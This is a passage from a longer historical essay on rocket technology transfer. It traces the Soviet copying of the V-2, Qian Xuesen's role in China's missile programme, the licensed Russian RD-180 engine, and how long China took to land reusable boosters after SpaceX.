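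The Soviet Union got what was left. In *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, the economic historian Harrison (2000) drew on Soviet archives to list what Soviet engineers found, including ten complete V-2s, more than fifty tested combustion chambers, a usable engine test site and many loose parts. The engineers used a consignment of German government papers stranded in Prague to replace some of the missing documents, and found the papers on the guidance system in Vienna.

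The Soviets had much less luck recruiting people. Boris Chertok, a Soviet guidance engineer, told Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* that the emissaries he sent into the American zone to approach the leading specialists had little success. Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance expert, was the only senior man who came over. He did not want to leave Germany, and the Americans were offering work only in the United States.

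Soviet engineers had seen parts of a V-2 before the war ended. In the late summer of 1944 the Red Army overran a German test range in Poland, and a small team in Moscow worked out the missile's layout from the wreckage within about two months. The aviation minister broke up the team in November, after the leading aircraft designers told him they saw no military use for such rockets in the near future. The Soviet government therefore had much of the design information only weeks after Germany fielded the missile, but did not use it.

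Information had also gone the other way. Soviet investigators found German air ministry files containing detailed drawings of a missile that one of their colleagues had designed in the late 1930s, when all such work was secret. Nobody has explained how the Germans got the drawings, which do not seem to have influenced the V-2.

### Working beside the Germans, then without them

In July 1945 Chertok set up an institute near Nordhausen to reconstruct the V-2 with German help. Similar establishments opened across the Soviet zone, and by the spring of 1946 they employed about 1,200 German rocket specialists. Food rations, protection from prosecution as former Nazis and the chance to work in Germany attracted them. Later that year the Soviet authorities combined the groups around Nordhausen into a new institute. Chertok's *Rockets and People* describes the meeting at which they announced it and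 made Sergei Korolev its chief designer.

Korolev had designed rocket aircraft in the 1930s. The secret police arrested him in 1938 and sent him to a gold mine in eastern Siberia, and he spent most of the war as a prisoner in design offices. Several other Soviet rocket engineers were also imprisoned, and some were shot. The survivors still knew how to design and test rocket engines, so the Soviet Union had some absorptive capacity.

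A government decree of 13 May 1946 ordered that a Soviet specialist work alongside each German and learn what the German knew. But the Germans were slow to teach, Harrison explains, because their knowledge was all they had to bargain with. Once the Soviet engineers had learned it, the Germans might lose their rations and protection.

On 22 October 1946, without warning, Soviet troops put more than 2,500 German specialists from many industries on trains to the Soviet Union, together with about 4,000 relatives. Few of the specialists worked on rockets. RussianSpaceWeb counts 177 who did, of whom 136 went to the main missile institute outside Moscow, while other counts reach about 300. Moscow probably wanted to end the work in Germany because it was hard to keep secret so close to the American zone, and because the Soviet Union was publicly demanding that Germany disarm. It had planned the move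 months ahead, as the May decree had ordered housing for several hundred Germans to be ready by 15 October.

The German specialists were useful to the Soviet programme for about a year. In October 1947 they helped to launch captured and reassembled V-2s from a new range at Kapustin Yar, east of Stalingrad. The first two flew about 200 kilometres but landed far off course, one by about 180 kilometres. Two of the Germans, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, traced the fault to the guidance system and fixed it. The ministry gave each German specialist at the range 15,000 roubles, five times Chertok's monthly salary. Five of the eleven missiles reached the target area, about the same rate as the Germans had managed in the war.

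After that the Soviet authorities moved the remaining Germans to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow where some had lived since 1946. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the branch there was meant to keep them employed and away from the institute's main work. They designed a series of missiles, beginning with the R-10, an improved V-2. Meanwhile, Korolev was designing a similar missile, the R-2, without the Germans' knowledge.

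Harrison gives several reasons for this treatment. The authorities expected to send the Germans home one day and wanted them to know as little as possible. Korolev had lost six years to prison and had no intention of spending the rest of his career on German designs. The ministry could let German aircraft designers build and fly experimental prototypes, but long-range missiles cost far more, and the ministry could not afford to build both the German design and the Soviet one. The R-10 remained a paper design. By the end of 1953 nearly all the Germans had gone home, although a few guidance specialists had to stay longer.

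Soviet secrecy therefore kept the Soviet Union from using much of what it had taken. Designers need to know what their colleagues are testing and what has failed, but the Germans on the island were cut off from that information. Harrison adds that the Germans' skill lay largely in how they had worked together as a big group, which the Soviets broke up by moving people between tasks and constantly watching them.

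### Copying the missile in Soviet steel

Korolev's engineers had to build the R-1, the Soviet copy of the V-2, from Soviet materials. That was the main difficulty, as it had been with the Tu-4 bomber. According to Fourmilab's review of Chertok's second volume, Soviet industry did not make the alloys, seals, gaskets and insulation the Germans had used. By Chertok's count, the V-2 contained 86 types and sizes of steel, and in 1947 Soviet factories could offer close equivalents for 32 of them. They could match 21 of the 59 non-ferrous metals, and 48 of the 87 rubbers, plastics and other non-metals.

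Even a close equivalent could fail in use. For example, a seal beside the liquid oxygen must stay flexible at about −180°C, and a substitute that looked the same at room temperature could crack and leak.

In the autumn of 1948 the Soviets launched twelve R-1s, by Harrison's count, and seven reached the target area. The R-1 was a copy of the V-2 with a stronger tail and a modified guidance system. The Soviet army took it into service in November 1950, a little over six years after Germany had fielded the V-2. Soviet engineers had possessed complete missiles since 1945, so they spent about five of those years building the copy.

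Stalin and his officials insisted on starting with a copy of the German missile, although Korolev would have liked to skip it and the engineers wanted to move on sooner. Their complaint had some merit, since the copy, the R-1, had the V-2's short range and poor accuracy and was not worth much as a weapon. But a new industry needed something to practise on. Because the V-2 design was already known to fly, the industry could learn about materials and factories without wondering whether problems came from the design.

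### From the R-2 to the R-7

The V-2's warhead did not separate from the rest of the missile, so the whole body had to be strong enough to survive re-entry, and it often broke up anyway. In 1947 Korolev proposed that the R-2's warhead should separate once the engine had stopped. Only the warhead then had to survive re-entry, so the rest of the missile could be lighter. The V-2 also carried its two propellant tanks inside an outer shell. The R-2 saved more weight by using the wall of its alcohol tank as the missile's skin.

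These changes doubled the range to about 600 kilometres. Experimental versions flew in 1949, and the R-2 entered service in 1951. The R-5, which first flew in 1953, used the same construction for both tanks and reached 1,200 kilometres. Its engine was the last enlarged version of the V-2's. In 1956 a version of the R-5 became the first Soviet missile to carry a nuclear warhead.

The R-7 departed almost completely from the German design. In August 1957 it became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance, and that October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Four boosters surrounded a central rocket, and all five lit on the ground because the engineers did not yet trust an engine to start in flight. The R-7 burned kerosene instead of the V-2's alcohol and steered with small swivelling engines instead of graphite vanes. In each main engine, one set of pumps fed four smaller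 combustion chambers, because the flame in a single very large chamber tended to pulse violently enough to destroy it.

The Soviet Union had taken nine years to get from the first R-1 to the R-7. Harrison points out that it built such a large rocket partly because its early nuclear bombs were so heavy, while the United States spent longer making its bombs smaller and then needed smaller missiles. So the Soviet success in 1957 partly reflected less advanced warheads.

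### How much did the Germans contribute?

Soviet writers played down the German contribution for decades. Censorship does not fully explain this, because Grigori Tokaty, a Soviet rocket specialist who defected to Britain in 1948, did the same. He argued that Soviet designers had many of the ideas first and failed only to produce them in quantity. Harrison corrects him, noting that a small Soviet rocket of 1933 was in no way comparable to the V-2, and that a German rocket fighter Tokaty listed as later than its Soviet rival had a forerunner that flew before the Soviet plane.

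Chertok wrote that the R-7 was free of the "birthmarks" of German technology, and the German-born writer Willy Ley held that the Germans had built nothing for the Russians. The American historian Antony Sutton, however, traced most Soviet machinery of any kind to Western originals, and the German historian Olaf Przybilski has pointed to resemblances between later Soviet rockets and designs from the island. The best candidate for a design that influenced them is the R-14, a cone-shaped missile that Gröttrup's team designed in 1949 to carry three tons for 3,000 kilometres, with a swivelling engine and no fins. The R-7's boosters are also tapered, and Korolev visited the island that October to review the work, so he could have taken ideas from it.

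Resemblance is weak evidence of copying here, as it is for the J-35 fighter. A designer of any nationality who wants to save weight and drop the fins will consider a conical shape. The R-7's central idea, a cluster of rockets burning side by side, came from studies by the Soviet engineer Mikhail Tikhonravov, while the R-14 had a single stage.

American intelligence gave the Germans more credit. NSA's *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)*, an internal article since declassified, concluded that the Germans had enabled the Soviets to "leap years ahead". It also reports that, as far as the Germans knew, the Soviet Union produced none of the missiles they had designed there. Much of the article's evidence seems to come from Germans who had returned home. They could describe their own work in detail but had seen very little of Korolev's, so they were poorly placed to know how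 much of their work he had used.

The two claims are consistent if the leap came early. Between 1945 and 1947 the Germans completed drawings, explained how to test engines and repaired the guidance. Soviet engineers who had never handled a large rocket learned quickly beside them. The Germans told the Americans that these engineers advanced "with astonishing rapidity". There is little sign that the Germans contributed much after 1947.

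According to Harrison, the most valuable thing the Soviet Union gained from Germany was the knowledge that a big long-range missile was possible, followed by the hardware and documents, and then the people. He admits that economists would expect the reverse order, but explains that the Soviet Union already had good rocket engineers and had never conceived of anything like the V-2. His reasoning implies that the order would differ for a country with other gaps, and he thinks the German engineers were probably worth more to the Americans.

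By his ranking, Germany gave away the most valuable item when it used the missile, and nothing the Americans did at Nordhausen could take it back. The Americans made a serious attempt at denial by removing most of the documents and the best engineers, but the Soviet Union still flew a copy three years later. With von Braun and his papers it might have taken two years, but the Soviet Union would still have lacked the steels and rubbers it needed.

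The United States, meanwhile, was slow to use what it had taken. Von Braun's group spent its first years in Texas and New Mexico helping the army launch captured V-2s. The group's own missile, the Redstone, first flew in 1953 and entered service in 1958, two years after the nuclear version of the Soviet R-5, which had several times the Redstone's range. American leaders were relying on bombers and gave long-range missiles little money until the mid-1950s. The group proved its ability later, when it launched the first American satellite in January 1958 and then built the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

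### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer with the temporary rank of colonel, was one of the American officers who questioned von Braun in 1945. He had come to the United States in 1935 and become a leading specialist in high-speed flight at the California Institute of Technology, where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The laboratory developed the Corporal, the first ballistic missile the American army fielded.

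In June 1950 the authorities withdrew Qian's security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to a Communist Party group in California in the late 1930s. He denied it. No longer able to do secret work, he decided to go home to China, and customs officers seized his luggage, which was full of technical papers. The immigration service held him for two weeks. The government then ruled that he should be deported but would not let him go, because it thought he knew too much. He spent five years teaching and writing in Los Angeles, with restrictions on his movement.

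The United States released him in August 1955, while it was negotiating in Geneva to free Americans held in China. He sailed in September and arrived on 8 October. American officials had spent longer preventing him from leaving than trying to remove him, so "expulsion" is only partly accurate. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Nobody has published proof that he spied for China.

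By then Qian had not seen classified American work for five years, and the rockets he knew best from before 1950 were smaller than the ones the Soviet Union already had in service. He brought mostly general skills, such as teaching and organising research on a problem that nobody around him had solved. Much of his theory was in print, including a textbook on automatic control published in New York in 1954.

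Qian also had influence with China's leaders, many of whom assumed that the country should build up its air force first. He argued that missiles would be easier, because a missile flies only once, while an aircraft must keep a pilot safe and be made of materials that last for hundreds of flights. China later did better at missiles than at fighter engines, which suggests that he was right. In October 1956 the government opened a missile research institute with Qian at its head. Most of the staff were new graduates, and he gave them introductory lectures himself.

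### The R-2 in China

At first the Soviet Union offered China only a couple of R-1s for teaching. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted Chinese support after a struggle with rivals in Moscow, agreed to give much more. Two R-2s arrived that December with a Soviet unit to demonstrate them, and drawings and advisers followed. The gift was generous, but the R-2 was an old design that had been in Soviet service for six years, and the newer R-7 had already flown.

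Chinese factories began building a copy under the code name 1059, which stood for October 1959, their target date for finishing it. They missed it by a year. The alliance was failing by then, and in July 1960 Moscow announced that it would withdraw all its experts from China. The missile advisers left in August. On 5 November China successfully launched its copy, later renamed the DF-1. Air Power Australia's *PLA Ballistic Missiles* gives its years of service as 1961 to 1967.

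The withdrawal came too late to stop the DF-1, because China had already received the drawings, sample missiles and more than two years of instruction. According to Chinese accounts, it even removed an obstacle, because Soviet advisers had insisted that Chinese-made liquid oxygen was too impure to use. In September, after the advisers had left, Chinese crews used it to launch a Soviet R-2 without trouble, according to these accounts. The withdrawal did hurt projects at an earlier stage. China had also begun to reverse engineer the R-11FM, a Soviet naval missile, but cancelled the attempt in 1961, according to Air Power Australia.

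The DF-2 was the first missile that Chinese engineers designed themselves. They enlarged the R-2 to reach about 1,000 kilometres, far enough to hit Japan. The first one flew on 21 March 1962, went out of control and crashed near the launch site after about a minute.

The investigators found that the engine structure was too weak for the higher thrust and that the designers had treated the missile as if it were rigid. A longer, thinner missile bends slightly in flight. The gyroscopes registered the bending as a change of direction, and the steering system tried to correct it, which could make the bending worse. The R-2 was short and stiff enough for its designers to ignore this. Its drawings gave the right dimensions but did not show which ones would cause trouble if changed.

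The institute built new test stands, tested the engines and then the whole missile on the ground, and adopted a rule, which Chinese accounts credit to Qian, that no missile should fly with a known fault. The revised DF-2 flew successfully on 29 June 1964. On 27 October 1966 an improved version carried a live nuclear warhead about 900 kilometres across western China, and the warhead exploded on target.

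| | United States | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main gains | Leading engineers, 100 missiles, 14 tons of documents | Factories, parts, a few missiles, some documents, mostly junior staff | Missiles, drawings, advisers |
| When | 1945 | 1945 | 1957 |
| Copy first flew | Built none | 1948 (R-1) | 1960 (DF-1) |
| Next design first flew successfully | 1953 (Redstone) | 1949 (R-2) | 1964 (DF-2) |
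| Nuclear missile in service | 1958 (Redstone) | 1956 (R-5M) | 1966 (DF-2A) |

The American column covers only von Braun's group, because the Corporal was in service some years before the Redstone. China and the Soviet Union each took about three years to fly a copy, even though China had the complete drawings and willing teachers and the Soviet Union did not. China began with a much weaker industry, and its copy was due during a famine. It then took more than three more years to fly its own design, whereas Korolev took about one. Korolev's engineers had built rockets for fifteen years before they saw a V-2, while most of Qian's had never seen a rocket before 1956.

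### What did Qian's departure cost?

Losing one excellent engineer had little detectable effect on American rocketry. The United States had many others and had kept von Braun's whole group. Its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, flew its full range in November 1958, fifteen months after the R-7, and by the early 1960s the country was well ahead in the number of such missiles.

China's gain is harder to estimate. The DF-1 was a Soviet missile, and China would probably have received it without Qian, because Khrushchev's reasons for the gift were political. Several senior engineers had also trained abroad. Ren Xinmin, who led engine development, had a doctorate from the University of Michigan, and Tu Shou'e, a leading missile designer, had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Carrigan found the same pattern in nuclear programmes. China's leaders were also unusually determined.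 In 1961, during the famine, they debated giving up the missile and bomb programmes but decided to continue.

Qian most likely saved China time by steering it towards missiles early and by training people who would otherwise have had to learn from books and failures. But he did not build the programme alone, and the first DF-2 failed despite his presence. Help like his might save a few years for a country with hardly any rocket engineers, though nobody has measured this, and far less time for a country with thousands.

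Gröttrup knew more about large rockets in 1946 than Qian did in 1955, and he had a team with him. Yet he had little influence on Soviet missiles after the first year because the Soviet government never trusted him with its plans, while China put Qian in charge. American officials had shut Qian out in the same way in 1950, when they withdrew his clearance to protect their rocket work. They had no evidence that he had given anything away, and their decision led to his move to China, the country where they least wanted him to work.

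## Rocket engines sold with their drawings, and reusable boosters

After 1945 the Soviet Union had to piece the V-2 together from scattered parts and papers. Fifty years later Russia, short of money, sold the United States one of its best rocket engines along with a licence to manufacture it. The American buyers had sample engines, documents and the designers' cooperation, more than spies usually obtain. Something other than secrecy must therefore have slowed them down.

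### Why hot oxygen destroys metal

The engine, the RD-180, comes from the Russian firm Energomash and burns kerosene with liquid oxygen. Its pumps have to force both liquids into a chamber where the pressure is about 260 times that of the atmosphere. A turbine drives the pumps, and a small burner, the preburner, makes the hot gas that spins the turbine. Simpler engines dump this gas overboard, which wastes a few per cent of the propellant. The RD-180 is a staged combustion engine, which sends the gas on into the main chamber, where it burns. At sea level it gets about a tenth more push from each kilogram of propellant than the Merlin, the simpler kerosene engine on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

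If the preburner mixed its propellants in balanced proportions, the gas would melt the turbine, so the preburner runs with a large excess of one of them to keep the gas cooler. Excess kerosene leaves soot, which clogs the engine. Soviet designers chose excess oxygen because an oxygen-rich mixture burns cleanly and oxygen is plentiful, making up 73 per cent of the propellant by weight. Engineers call this method oxygen-rich staged combustion.

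The drawback is that the turbine and the ducts behind it sit in a stream of nearly pure oxygen, at several hundred degrees and a higher pressure than the main chamber. Most metals will burn in it. A thin layer of oxide normally protects steel, but a speck of grit can scratch it, and the bare metal then reacts and heats the metal beside it. The engine's casing can catch fire within a fraction of a second. The Soviets used resistant alloys and coated the exposed surfaces with an unreactive enamel. As with the F-35's radar-absorbing coating, the hard part is applying the enamel, which must cover the inside of a curved duct without a pinhole.

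American industry had little practice building engines like the RD-180. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Testimony on Assured Access to Space* (2014), Daniel Dumbacher, a former NASA official, said that after the Apollo programme the government had mostly paid for solid-fuel and hydrogen engines. He thought the United States could build an equivalent of the RD-180 but named three risks: materials failing in high-pressure oxygen, unstable combustion, and starting the engine. Howard Mitchell, a retired general who had just led a Pentagon study of the RD-180, said that an instability destroys an engine in less than a second and nobody can stop it.

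### The licence

Mitchell also explained how the Russian engine came to be on an American rocket. In the 1990s the Russians told General Dynamics, which then made the Atlas rocket, that for $100,000 they could adapt an existing engine to fit it. The first engines cost only $10 million each. The US government also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed in Russia. The RD-180 first flew on an Atlas in May 2000, and in more than a hundred flights since then it has never caused the loss of a rocket.

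Officials saw the danger of depending on the Russian engine from the start. According to a later Senate hearing, Defense Secretary William Perry made it a condition in 1995 that production move to the United States within four years. Pratt & Whitney, an American engine maker, held the licence through a joint venture with Energomash. Production did not move, and in 2005 Pratt & Whitney was planning to start it in 2008, but the government then decided to keep a stockpile of Russian-made engines instead.

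Russia seized Crimea in March 2014, and in May its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, threatened to stop supplying engines for American military launches. The United States had about 15 in stock, enough for roughly two years. *Air Force RD-180 Alternatives Study Finds No Easy Answers* reports that in the worst case in Mitchell's study, 31 launches would have been delayed, at a cost of $5 billion. SpaceNews puts the average delay in that case at three and a half years.

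The obvious remedy was to use the licence. Officials and companies put forward these estimates in 2014:

| Option | Estimate from | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the RD-180 in the United States | Defense Department | 5 years | About $1 billion |
| Develop a new American engine | Alan Estevez, Pentagon procurement official | 5 to 8 years | $1 billion to $2 billion |
| Develop the AR1, a new kerosene engine | Aerojet Rocketdyne, its designer | 4 years | $0.8 billion to $1 billion |

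General Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, also spoke of $1 billion and five years, according to Defense Daily's *RD-180 Study Committee Members Taking Shape*, but he was describing a "domestic alternative", which could mean either a copy or a new design. The AR1 figures come from a company lobbying for the contract, as Behind the Black's *Aerojet Rocketdyne says it can replace the Russian rocket engines* complains. Even so, these estimates imply that a full set of drawings, a licence and a working example would have saved at most a few years and perhaps nothing, so T_build was close to T_own in the model's terms.

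Mitchell's study concluded that making the RD-180 in the United States was "doable" but would take too long to fill the gap, and it recommended a new American engine. Michael Griffin, a former NASA administrator and the study's deputy chairman, thought American factories could reproduce the metallurgy (Defense Daily's *U.S. Can Replicate RD-180 Metallurgy Technology, Engine Study Committee Chair Says*). He doubted that they should bother, since the technology was 40 years old. Kendall, the Pentagon official who had testified about the F-35 thefts, was more cautious and said the United States still had technical work to do before it could make the engine (Defense Daily's *U.S. License For Domestic RD-180 Production Lasts Through 2022, Kendall Says*).

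The United States kept deciding that buying the RD-180 was cheaper than copying it. In 2014, Shelton, the general in charge of Air Force Space Command, still told senators that "if we can continue to buy RD-180s, we ought to buy them". The United States did not try to copy the engine and fail, so the case is weak evidence about how hard copying it would have been. It is better evidence about absorptive capacity, because a country does not learn to make a product by buying it finished for twenty years.

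Replacing the engine took much longer than the companies promised. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF: RD-180 Replacement Requires New Launch Vehicle* reported that five of them told a House subcommittee their engines would be ready by 2019, while General John Hyten, Shelton's successor, warned that any new engine would also need a new rocket or major changes to the Atlas. NASA's Robert Lightfoot had made the same point to the Senate, saying that changing a car's engine would probably mean changing the car a bit as well. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch at a Crossroads* describes the resulting dispute between some members of Congress, who wanted to concentrate on an engine, and the Air Force, which wanted a slower transition.

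Hyten was right. United Launch Alliance (ULA), the company that flies the Atlas, chose the BE-4, an engine that Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin was already developing. Like the RD-180, the BE-4 uses an oxygen-rich preburner, but it burns methane, so ULA had to design a new rocket, the Vulcan. ULA announced the choice in September 2014 and expected the Vulcan to fly in 2019, but it first flew in January 2024. Russia stopped selling and servicing the RD-180 in March 2022 after invading Ukraine, but ULA already had every engine it needed for the remaining Atlas flights. The production licence also expired in 2022, without having been used.

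Another American firm, Aerojet, had a similar experience with the NK-33, an older Soviet engine of the same kind. It bought about forty that had been in storage since the 1970s and acquired the right to make more, but it refurbished the old engines for the Antares rocket and never built a new one. In October 2014 an Antares exploded seconds after take-off and fell back onto its launch site, and investigators traced the explosion to an engine's oxygen pump.

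### From the RD-120 to the YF-100

China learned the same technology with less help. Its older rockets used engines it had developed in the 1960s and 1970s, which burned toxic liquids that ignite on contact. It supposedly learned from the RD-120, an engine designed by Energomash for the upper stage of the Soviet Zenit rocket and built in a Ukrainian factory.

| Step | Date | How well established |
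|---|---|---|
| China obtains a few RD-120s | 1990s | Widely repeated, but no seller has published a contract |
| Work starts on the YF-100 | 2000 | Chinese accounts |
| Complete engines run successfully on the ground | By 2005 | Chinese accounts |
| The government certifies the engine | May 2012 | Chinese announcement |
| First flight, on the Long March 6 | 20 September 2015 | Public launch |

Histories of the Chinese programme differ on how many RD-120 engines China bought and whether Russians or Ukrainians sold them. Nobody outside the programme has shown whether drawings or instruction came with them. China probably did buy the engines, since many independent writers report the purchase, but the claim that the YF-100 derives from the RD-120 is an inference from that purchase and the similarity of the two engines.

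The RD-120 and the YF-100 both burn kerosene in a single chamber and use an oxygen-rich preburner, at fairly similar chamber pressures. But the YF-100 produces about 60 per cent more thrust in a vacuum. It also has to light on the ground and swivel to steer, while the RD-120 lights at high altitude and is fixed in place. Chinese engineers could not have built the YF-100 simply by enlarging the RD-120's parts. The crash of the first DF-2 missile, an enlarged R-2, had shown that enlarging a design was not enough. But they could have learned from the RD-120 what a working preburner looks like inside, what alloys and coatings it uses, and how the engine behaves on a test stand.

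The first tests of the YF-100 suggest that much was still missing. By Chinese accounts, the first four complete engines failed one after another. Two exploded at start-up, and hot gas burned through the other two. Both kinds of failure are among the three risks that Dumbacher later listed for an American engine. China needed about fifteen years from the start of the programme to the first flight. That was still earlier than the United States, which first put a satellite into orbit with an oxygen-rich engine of its own making in 2024. The United States had better documents, but it could also buy finished engines by the hundred, which China could not.

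### Patents and launch videos

SpaceX landed the first stage, or booster, of a Falcon 9 at Cape Canaveral on 21 December 2015, while the upper stage carried satellites into orbit. No one had landed an orbital rocket's booster before. The booster is the largest and most expensive part of the rocket, and until then every launch company had thrown it away.

Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX, told Wired in 2012 that the company had essentially no patents. He said its main long-term competition was in China, and that if SpaceX published patents, "the Chinese would just use them as a recipe book". A patent gives the inventor a monopoly of about twenty years in return for a full description of the invention. That is a poor trade if the likely copier is a foreign state's own rocket builder, which SpaceX could hardly expect to sue successfully. American export law also treats rocket technology as a weapon,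 so SpaceX's engineers could not lawfully have advised a Chinese company.

A patent would have revealed little more about the method of landing, which anyone could watch. SpaceX broadcast its launches live, with the rocket's speed and altitude on the screen, so a student could work out when the engines fired and how hard the booster braked. The videos showed the folding legs and the four grid-shaped fins that steer the booster through the air. SpaceX had also released film of Grasshopper, a test rocket that made hops of up to 744 metres in 2012 and 2013. An American test rocket, the DC-X, had already taken off and landed upright in the 1990s. When Blue Origin patented the landing of boosters on ships, SpaceX challenged the patent, citing a 1998 Japanese paper that described the same method, and in 2015 most of the patent's claims were cancelled.

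SpaceX kept the harder things private, including its engine designs, the landing software, the heat protection and what its technicians learned from opening up boosters that had flown.

### The mathematics of landing

The basic method for steering the final descent was public too. Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published it in 2007, in a journal paper about landing on Mars. Lars Blackmore, also at the laboratory, extended it with Açıkmeşe and others before moving to SpaceX, where he led the team working on landing the Falcon 9.

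A booster coming in to land has almost empty tanks, so a single engine at its lowest setting can push harder than the booster weighs. The booster therefore cannot hover while the computer corrects a mistake, and has to reach zero speed at the moment it reaches the ground. Suppose it is falling at 250 metres a second and the engine can slow it by 10 metres a second every second. Stopping takes 25 seconds and 3,125 metres. If the engine lights one second late, the booster has 2,875 metres left and hits the ground at about 70 metres a second.

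The computer must choose how hard the engine pushes, and in which direction, for every instant until touchdown, using as little fuel as possible. If T is the thrust (a push with a direction), |T| its strength, m the booster's mass, v its velocity and g gravity, the motion follows

dv/dt = g + T/m and dm/dt = −a|T|

where a is a constant that says how much fuel the engine burns for a given thrust. The engine works only between two limits:

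Tmin ≤ |T| ≤ Tmax

The lower limit on thrust makes the problem hard. A set of choices is convex if the midpoint between any two allowed choices is also allowed. In a convex problem, a plan that no small change can improve is the best possible plan, so a computer can find it by making small improvements until none are left. The engine's choices are not convex. Full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right are both allowed, but their midpoint is zero thrust, which is not allowed because the engine cannot run below Tmin. A computer that searches by small improvements can therefore get stuck on a bad plan with no way to detect this.

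Açıkmeşe and Ploen added one more number, G, which stands for the thrust that the rocket pays for in fuel. They then changed the rules to

|T| ≤ G, Tmin ≤ G ≤ Tmax, dm/dt = −aG

and asked for the plan with the smallest total G. Now zero thrust is allowed, as long as the rocket pays for at least Tmin. The gap in the middle has gone and the choices are convex.

The new problem also allows plans that no engine could fly, such as burning enough fuel for 40 tons of thrust but producing only 10. The paper's main result is a proof that, under conditions a landing normally meets, the best plan never does this. At nearly every moment, pushing in some direction helps. The rocket burns enough fuel for a thrust of G whether or not it produces that much, so the best plan uses all of G in that direction, and |T| equals G throughout. Solving the easy problem therefore also solves the hard one, a method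 engineers call lossless convexification.

Dividing by the changing mass causes another difficulty, which the paper removes by working with the logarithm of the mass and closely approximating one of the limits. What remains is a standard type of problem that software can solve to any required accuracy in a predictable number of steps, which matters when a rocket has 25 seconds left. In 2010 Blackmore, Açıkmeşe and Daniel Scharf showed how a rocket can land as near as possible to a target it can no longer reach. In a 2016 article for the National Academy of Engineering, Blackmore named the program that SpaceX used to generate its solver, CVXGEN, which two Stanford researchers had written and described in print.

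Chinese engineers read the same journals and added to them. In 2019 Xinfu Liu of the Beijing Institute of Technology published a version that also uses the air flowing past the booster to steer it. SpaceX's landing software surely contains much that no paper mentions, such as how it handles wind, sloshing fuel and a slow engine start. But China had the central idea at least eight years before the Falcon 9 landed.

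### Chinese landings

Chinese companies began with short hops. LinkSpace, a start-up, flew a small rocket to 300 metres and landed it in 2019, seven years after Grasshopper's first hop. In September 2024 LandSpace, a private company founded in 2015, flew a test stage to 10 kilometres, shut its engine down, lit it again and landed. In February 2026 the state programme brought a test version of its Long March 10 moon rocket down under control into the sea. Attempts on orbital flights started in December 2025:

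| Date | Rocket | Developer | Result for the booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Zhuque-3 | LandSpace | Crashed near the edge of the landing pad |
| 23 December 2025 | Long March 12A | State | Lost during the landing attempt |
| 10 July 2026 | Long March 10B | State | Caught in a net on a platform at sea |
| 19 August 2026 | Zhuque-3, second flight | LandSpace | Landed on legs in Gansu, in the north-west |

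All four rockets reached orbit. Scripps News' *China advances reusable rocket program with successful booster recovery* (2026) says several attempts failed in the months before July.

The Zhuque-3's first landing failed because of its engines. Project commander Dai Zheng said the landing burn began about 3.3 kilometres up and the engine lit, but then burned abnormally, according to Global Times' *Zhuque-3 chief commander reveals cause of Y1 rocket's failed recovery* (2026). LandSpace used data from the crash to prepare the second flight, which succeeded eight and a half months later. A SpaceX patent on landing would hardly have helped, because the problem was how LandSpace's own engine behaved while falling through the air at speed.

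The Long March 10B succeeded on its first flight (Wall, *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time*, 2026). The booster has no landing legs, and a net system on the platform catches it (Xinhua, *Nation nails reusable rocket landing in stunning sea catch*, 2026). This method, which is not a copy of SpaceX's, saves the weight of legs but requires a special platform. The Chinese space agency called the landing a "major breakthrough" (CNA, *China successfully lands reusable rocket for the first time*, 2026).

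China was therefore ten years and almost seven months behind SpaceX in landing an orbital booster. The gap in reuse is a better measure of the lead, because a booster that lands and never flies again saves no money. SpaceX flew a used booster in March 2017. By November 2026 LandSpace had only ground-tested the nine engines from its August landing, which it called a step towards reuse (Global Times' *All 9 recovered engines from China’s Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*). Wall reported that the Long March 10B's booster was due to fly again by the end of 2026. Even if it does, China will have reused a booster more than nine and a half years after SpaceX.

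### Why it took ten years

Missing information explains little of China's ten-year delay. By December 2015 everyone could see that landing worked, and the outline of the method was public, but most of the ten years passed before China tried it. China then got from first attempt to first landing in seven months, and its two successful rockets landed on their first and second flights. SpaceX had taken 27 months from its first attempt to bring a Falcon 9 booster down gently, in September 2013, to its first landing, on the rocket's twentieth flight. Watching SpaceX probably helped China move faster.

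The best comparison is with firms that had none of China's handicaps. Blue Origin is American, could hire engineers from SpaceX, and could draw on Jeff Bezos's fortune. It landed New Shepard, a rocket that does not reach orbit, a month before SpaceX first landed an orbital booster. But it did not land an orbital booster of its own until November 2025, nine years and eleven months after SpaceX and only eight months before China. If secrecy and export law had been the main obstacles, Blue Origin should have been years ahead of China.

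The older Western companies did not seriously compete with reusable boosters. Europe's Ariane 6, approved in December 2014 and first flown in July 2024, is thrown away after each flight. ULA's Vulcan and Japan's H3 are also expendable, although both first flew years after SpaceX had made landings routine. ULA has said it may recover the Vulcan's engines, but not the whole booster.

Their managers doubted that reuse would pay, which was reasonable at their flight rates. LandSpace says the first stage accounts for about 70 per cent of the cost of building a Zhuque-3, and fuel for only 1 to 3 per cent of launch expenses. Suppose keeping fuel for the landing reduces the payload by a third, and overhauling a used stage costs a tenth as much as building one. Musk has given roughly these proportions for the Falcon 9. The cost per kilogram in orbit, compared with an expendable rocket, is then as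 follows.

| Flights per booster | Cost per kilogram (expendable = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150 |
| 2 | 103 |
| 3 | 87 |
| 10 | 65 |

A company has to fly each booster about three times before reuse saves much money, and that estimate leaves out the cost of the factory. A firm with ten launches a year and boosters that last ten flights needs only one new booster a year, but must still pay for the factory and its staff. In a 2018 interview with Der Spiegel, Alain Charmeau, then head of the company that makes the Ariane, gave this reason for not building a reusable rocket. SpaceX avoided the problem by becoming its own biggest customer. It has launched thousands of its Starlink internet satellites since 2019, and it flew the Falcon 9 more than 160 times in 2025.

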